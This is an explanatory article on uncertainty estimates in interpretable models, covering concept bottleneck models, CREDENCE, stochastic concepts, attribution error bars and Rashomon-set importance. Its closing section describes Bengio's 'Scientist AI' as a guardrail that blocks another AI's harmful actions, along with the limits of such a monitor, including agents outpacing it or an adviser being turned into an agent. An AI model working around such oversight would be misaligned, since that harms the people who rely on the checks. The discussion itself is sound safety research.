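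Comparing newer hallucination rates also requires checking which denominator each developer used. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, wrong answers make up 26% of all questions, 54% of the questions it answered, and 33% of the questions it did not get right. Each of these could reasonably be called a hallucination rate. A hospital choosing a model should ask for the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on questions like its own. It can then calculate all three rates and apply whatever penalty it thinks a wrong answer deserves.

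## Uncertainty attached to readable parts

A model with readable parts can show where its uncertainty comes from. If a concept bottleneck model attaches an uncertainty to each named concept, a radiologist can see whether the uncertainty in its prediction about a knee comes from the bone spurs or the joint space. When a language model abstains, by contrast, the user learns that the model was uncertain but usually not which fact was missing.

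Suppose the model computes the score $2a - b$, where $a$ is the probability of a bone spur and $b$ is the probability that the joint space is normal. Several concept predictors trained on the same data put $a$ between 0.2 and 0.8 and $b$ between 0.4 and 0.5. The lowest possible score is $2 \times 0.2 - 0.5 = -0.1$ and the highest is $2 \times 0.8 - 0.4 = 1.2$. For concepts with weights $w_k$ and intervals from $\underline{p}_k$ to $\overline{p}_k$, the width of the score's range is

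$$\sum_k |w_k|\,(\overline{p}_k - \underline{p}_k) = 2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.1 = 1.3.$$

The spur contributes 1.2 of the 1.3, so the radiologist should check it first. Once she sets $a$ to 1 or 0, the remaining range is only 0.1 wide. If she settled the joint space instead, the range would still be 1.2 wide. The weights matter as much as the intervals. If the spur's weight were 0.1, the joint space would contribute more than the spur.

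The calculation lets $a$ and $b$ vary independently, which can overstate the uncertainty. If one predictor outputs 0.8 for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$, and another outputs 0.2 for $a$ and 0.4 for $b$, their scores are 1.1 and 0, and neither reaches the ends of the calculated range.

### How CREDENCE measures each kind of uncertainty

Mukherjee and colleagues use this calculation in CREDENCE, a concept bottleneck model for text. One of their examples is the review "The waiter was efficient, I suppose." A model might be unsure whether this praises the service, either because it was trained on few such hedged sentences or because people would disagree about what the writer meant. CREDENCE estimates these two kinds of uncertainty separately.

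1. A frozen language model turns the text into a vector.
2. Five small adapters, called heads, each predict the probability of every concept. They differ in size and dropout rate, which keeps them from converging on the same predictions.
3. The lowest and highest of the five probabilities form the concept's interval. Their variance is its epistemic uncertainty.
4. A separate output predicts how ambiguous the text is about each concept. It learns this from records of how people labelled the training texts, and it supplies the aleatoric uncertainty.
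5. A linear classifier computes the answer from the average of the five heads, and the intervals give a range for each answer's score.

The table gives the rank correlation between each estimate and what it should track, for the version built on the language model RoBERTa. The comparison method is an ensemble of five complete concept bottleneck models.

| Data | Epistemic score and errors, CREDENCE | Same, ensemble | Aleatoric score and annotators' doubt, CREDENCE | Same, ensemble |
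|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 0.287 | 0.189 | 0.785 | 0.356 |
| Hate speech | 0.267 | 0.184 | 0.445 | 0.271 |
| Emotions | 0.071 | 0.052 | 0.198 | 0.118 |
| Film reviews | 0.342 | 0.274 | no data | no data |

CREDENCE did better throughout and took only 1.4 times as long per prediction as a single bottleneck model, while the ensemble took five times as long. Its large lead on ambiguity comes from the extra labels. When the researchers stopped training the ambiguity output on annotators' records, its correlation on restaurant reviews fell from 0.785 to 0.356, the same as the ensemble's.

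The restaurant labels also reflect missing information, which is slightly different from disagreement. Annotators marked 52% of all concept labels "unknown", and 76% of those for noise level. If a review never mentions noise, annotators may all agree that the text doesn't indicate the noise level. This uncertainty can fairly be called "aleatoric" because more training data would not reduce it, but a second reader would not reduce it either.

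The epistemic estimate is weaker. Errors come from ambiguity as well as ignorance, so a correlation with errors does not show that the heads' variance measures ignorance. All five heads take the same frozen vector as input, so they can agree on a wrong answer if that vector omits something. The intervals have no fixed confidence level because they widen as heads are added, from an average width of 0.112 with five heads to 0.195 with twenty.

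### Four responses to an uncertain case

Mukherjee and colleagues split the restaurant reviews at the median of each score and recommend a different action for each of the four groups.

| Epistemic | Aleatoric | Action | Accuracy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Automate | 78.8% | "The service was fantastic and the food was very good." |
| High | Low | Collect training data | 56.6% | "Lobster Mac & Cheese is incredible. Service was terrible." |
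| Low | High | Send to a person | 85.7% | "Disappointing." |
| High | High | Abstain | 65.3% | "Been there many times." |

The model was most accurate on the group of cases sent to a person. Mukherjee and colleagues explain that these cases need human review because some readers may reasonably reject the majority's label, even when the model predicts it correctly. That makes sense for a moderator who has to justify removing a post. It would do little for a hospital trying to catch wrong diagnoses, because a reviewer could fix at most 14 errors per 100 cases in this group, compared with 43 in the group marked for data collection. Collecting data may improve a future model but doesn't help current patients, so I think a hospital should also send the data-collection group to a radiologist.

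### Concepts as distributions

Earlier designs attach uncertainty to concepts without dividing it in two. In the model of Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models*, the network outputs a bell-shaped cloud of vectors for each concept. Training also places two anchor points, $z^+$ for "present" and $z^-$ for "absent". A vector $z$ from the cloud gives the concept the probability

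$$\sigma\bigl(a\,(\lVert z - z^- \rVert - \lVert z - z^+ \rVert)\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ converts a score to a probability and $a$ is a learned constant. If $a$ is 2, a vector at distance 3 from "absent" and 1 from "present" gives 0.98, and one equally far from both gives 0.5. The model averages over the cloud, and the cloud's size is the concept's uncertainty.

When Kim and colleagues covered half of a digit in an artificial image, the uncertainty about that digit rose. On the CUB bird photographs, their model was least accurate on the images with the most uncertainty. Its overall accuracy was 68.0%, compared with 67.0% for an ordinary bottleneck. The uncertainty mainly reflects how clearly a concept shows in the image, so it need not rise for an implant the network has never seen. It may not always reflect clarity either. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through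 Preference Optimization* (2025), which proposes a rival method, shows photographs in which Kim and colleagues' model had low uncertainty about concepts that were hard to see, though it presents them only as illustrations.

Kim and colleagues give each concept its own cloud, so correcting one leaves the others unchanged. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead predict one joint normal distribution over the scores of all the concepts. When a user moves the score of concept $i$ from its mean $\mu_i$ to $\eta_i$, the mean of every other concept $j$ shifts too:

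$$\mu_j^{\text{new}} = \mu_j + \frac{\Sigma_{ji}}{\Sigma_{ii}}\,(\eta_i - \mu_i),$$

where $\Sigma$ holds the variances and covariances. Suppose the score for spurs is −1 and the score for narrowing is 0, with variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.5. A radiologist sees a spur, and the software raises its score to 2. The score for narrowing rises by $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$, which takes its probability from 0.50 to 0.82, and its variance falls from 1 to 0.75.

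One correction can therefore fix several concepts, but it can also make a correct one wrong. If this patient has spurs without narrowing, the radiologist has introduced an error by entering a true value. To limit these errors, Vandenhirtz and colleagues keep the corrected scores within a 99% confidence region around the prediction.

The joint distribution did not reduce accuracy in their tests. On CUB, the better of their two versions identified 69.9% of the birds, compared with 67.7% for a bottleneck with hard concepts. Havasi and colleagues' design, which predicts concepts one after another, was about as accurate but took 15 times as long per prediction.

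Developers can also add the distribution to a model that is already trained. Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, froze a finished bottleneck model and trained only the part that predicts the covariances. This took 12 minutes, while training a stochastic model from scratch took over two hours. Averaged over a full sequence of corrections, accuracy on CUB rose from 95.5% to 96.8%. A hospital can switch off the added part and get the original predictions, which could matter if a regulator has approved only the original model.

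### Guided and random corrections

A radiologist cannot check 112 concepts for each image, so it matters which ones they check first. Kim and colleagues corrected groups of bird concepts from the most uncertain to the least, and accuracy rose faster than with random orders. Vandenhirtz and colleagues always corrected the concept whose probability was closest to 0.5. On CUB, this worked much better than choosing concepts at random, though random corrections also helped.

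These simulations probably overstate what a person could achieve, because both groups took the corrections from the species-level labels. If a bird's legs are hidden, a model should be unsure of their colour, but the simulated expert supplies a colour that nobody could see in the photograph. Real experts are sometimes unsure too, so *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) studies models trained on concept labels that are probabilities instead of yes or no.

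Choosing the probability closest to 0.5 also ignores the weights. In the example with $2a - b$, both intervals include or touch 0.5. If the average for $b$ were closer to 0.5, the radiologist would be directed to check the joint space, even though $a$ has twice the weight.

It is still unclear which kind of uncertainty should guide corrections. Mukherjee and colleagues report that correcting the concepts with the highest aleatoric uncertainty raised accuracy by 18.9 percentage points on average, compared with 4.3 for correcting those with the highest epistemic uncertainty. I would not rely on these figures. The gain on film reviews was 19.1 points, but CREDENCE was already about 90% accurate on that data set, so the test must have used a weaker model or only some of the reviews. On restaurant reviews, they say they corrected the top five concepts, but the data have only four, so both strategies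 would have corrected all four and should have given the same result. They also list random choice as a third strategy but don't give its result.

Sometimes a person can tell that a concept is wrong without knowing the right value, for example when a scan is smeared. *ReCBM* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets the user mark such a concept as unreliable. The model then stops using that concept as evidence about the others and re-estimates it from related concepts, using learned relations such as "spurs imply narrowing". In a test on images of blood cells, the researchers reversed half of the concept predictions. The model still classified 76.0% of the cells correctly, compared with 14.7% when it ignored the uncertainties. But they had set the uncertainty of every reversed concept to the maximum, so the test shows how well the model can do when every wrong concept is flagged, not whether it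 would notice its own mistakes.

### Narrow intervals around leaky concepts

A concept's interval describes doubt about the answer only if the answer depends on the concept's meaning, and with leakage it may not. In the earlier example, the label predictor told cats from dogs by multiplying the tiny difference between the fur and tail scores by 200. Suppose the heads put fur between 0.89 and 0.93. A user would correctly conclude that the model is sure the animal has fur, but that interval alone gives the final score a range of $200 \times 0.04 = 8$, enough to turn an almost certain cat into an almost certain dog. A designer should therefore display the range of the final score beside the concept intervals.

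This check does not work for concept embeddings, because the label predictor uses whole vectors and the interval covers only a probability. Vandenhirtz and colleagues suspected leakage in such a model on CIFAR-10, where it had the lowest concept accuracy and the highest label accuracy of the five designs they tested. Its concept probabilities were also the worst calibrated, with an error of 7.1%, compared with 2.2% for their own model.

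Leakage may also partly explain why corrections work better in some designs than in others. Almudévar and colleagues found that, on a set of animal photographs where every design leaked little, corrections worked almost equally well in all of them. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) proposes treating a mismatch between a concept's score and its meaning as its own form of uncertainty.

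Concept labels written by a language model may be wrong, and heads trained on them can all learn the same errors. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, estimate each label's uncertainty, with guarantees that do not depend on the data's distribution, and account for that uncertainty in training.

### Error bars on curves and attributions

Additive models can show uncertainty as a band around each feature's curve. Explainable boosting machines compute these bands by refitting the model on resampled data. *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles* (Bouchiat, Immer and colleagues, 2023) applies the Laplace approximation to the small network behind each curve. With these bands, a doctor could see, for example, that the curve for age is well determined at 60 but very uncertain at 95.

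The uncertainty of a prediction depends on the covariance between terms as well as the width of each curve's band. Suppose body weight and body mass index nearly always rise together in the records, so the data determine their joint effect but not how to divide it between them. For a typical patient, each term might have a variance of 0.25 and the two a covariance of −0.24. The variance of their sum is then $0.25 + 0.25 - 0.48 = 0.02$, so the prediction is reliable even though both curves have wide bands. A very tall patient, whose weight is high but whose index is not, may get a much less certain prediction.

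Post hoc explanations can also have error bars. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack et al., 2021) replaces the line-fitting step in LIME and in a common version of SHAP with Bayesian regression, which gives an interval for each feature's weight. The interval narrows as the software tries more variants of the input and widens if a line fits the model badly. The method can also estimate how many more variants it needs for a given precision. *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty Aware* (2023) argues for including uncertainty in explanations that describe a finished model in terms of concepts.

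These intervals show how far an estimate might be from the value the same method would give with unlimited variants, but not whether that value answers the user's question. In the clinic's toy model, the software can try every combination of inputs, so the Shapley values have no sampling error, but they still don't give the fall in risk that the doctor asked about.

### Features that some good models ignore

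An error bar computed for one model also doesn't account for other models that fit equally well. Suppose a hospital's records contain the same blood test in two columns, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Every model of the form $w x_1 + (1-w) x_2$ makes the same predictions, but scrambling $x_1$ ruins the predictions of the model with $w = 1$ and has no effect on those of the model with $w = 0$.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, proposed reporting a feature's lowest and highest importance across the models in the Rashomon set. For the duplicated blood test, the range starts at zero. If a feature's lowest value is well above zero, every good model in the class relies on it, which is a much stronger finding than a high value from one model.

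The range still depends on the class of models, the margin and the data. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (Donnelly et al., 2023) repeats the calculation on many resampled data sets, because a small change in the data can change which models count as good.

### The Scientist AI proposal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that combines readable parts with explicit uncertainty. It would have no goals and take no actions. One component, the world model, would propose theories to explain observations, preferably in a form people can read. The other would answer questions by weighting these theories by their probability. People could use the system for research or as a guardrail that blocks another AI's dangerous actions.

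A 2024 paper by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, works out how such a guardrail could treat uncertainty. Suppose two theories remain plausible:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm if it is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The average chance of harm is about 0.05, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.1 would allow the action. The cautious rule picks theory B, which has the largest product, and blocks the action because B's estimate is 0.5. The paper proves bounds on the true chance of harm for rules of this kind, assuming the true theory is among those considered.

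In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit with about $30 million, to develop the idea. He said its first task was to show that the method works, starting from openly available models. The 2025 paper is a research plan, and nobody appears to have published a test of a complete Scientist AI.

One economic objection, which Gwern Branwen made in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), is that systems that act will outperform systems that only advise, so companies will build the systems that act anyway. The guardrail partly answers this because it would work alongside agents, but Bengio has said it would need to be at least as capable as the agent it monitors. Someone could also turn the adviser into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answers.

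The technical objections resemble the problems of the smaller models above. Nobody can compute exact probabilities over all possible theories, and an approximation can give high probability to a wrong answer, as ensembles do when their members share a mistake. Readable theories may also predict less well than opaque ones, which would tempt developers to add a residual channel that no theory describes. The cautious rule also can't guard against a danger that none of the theories under consideration predicts.
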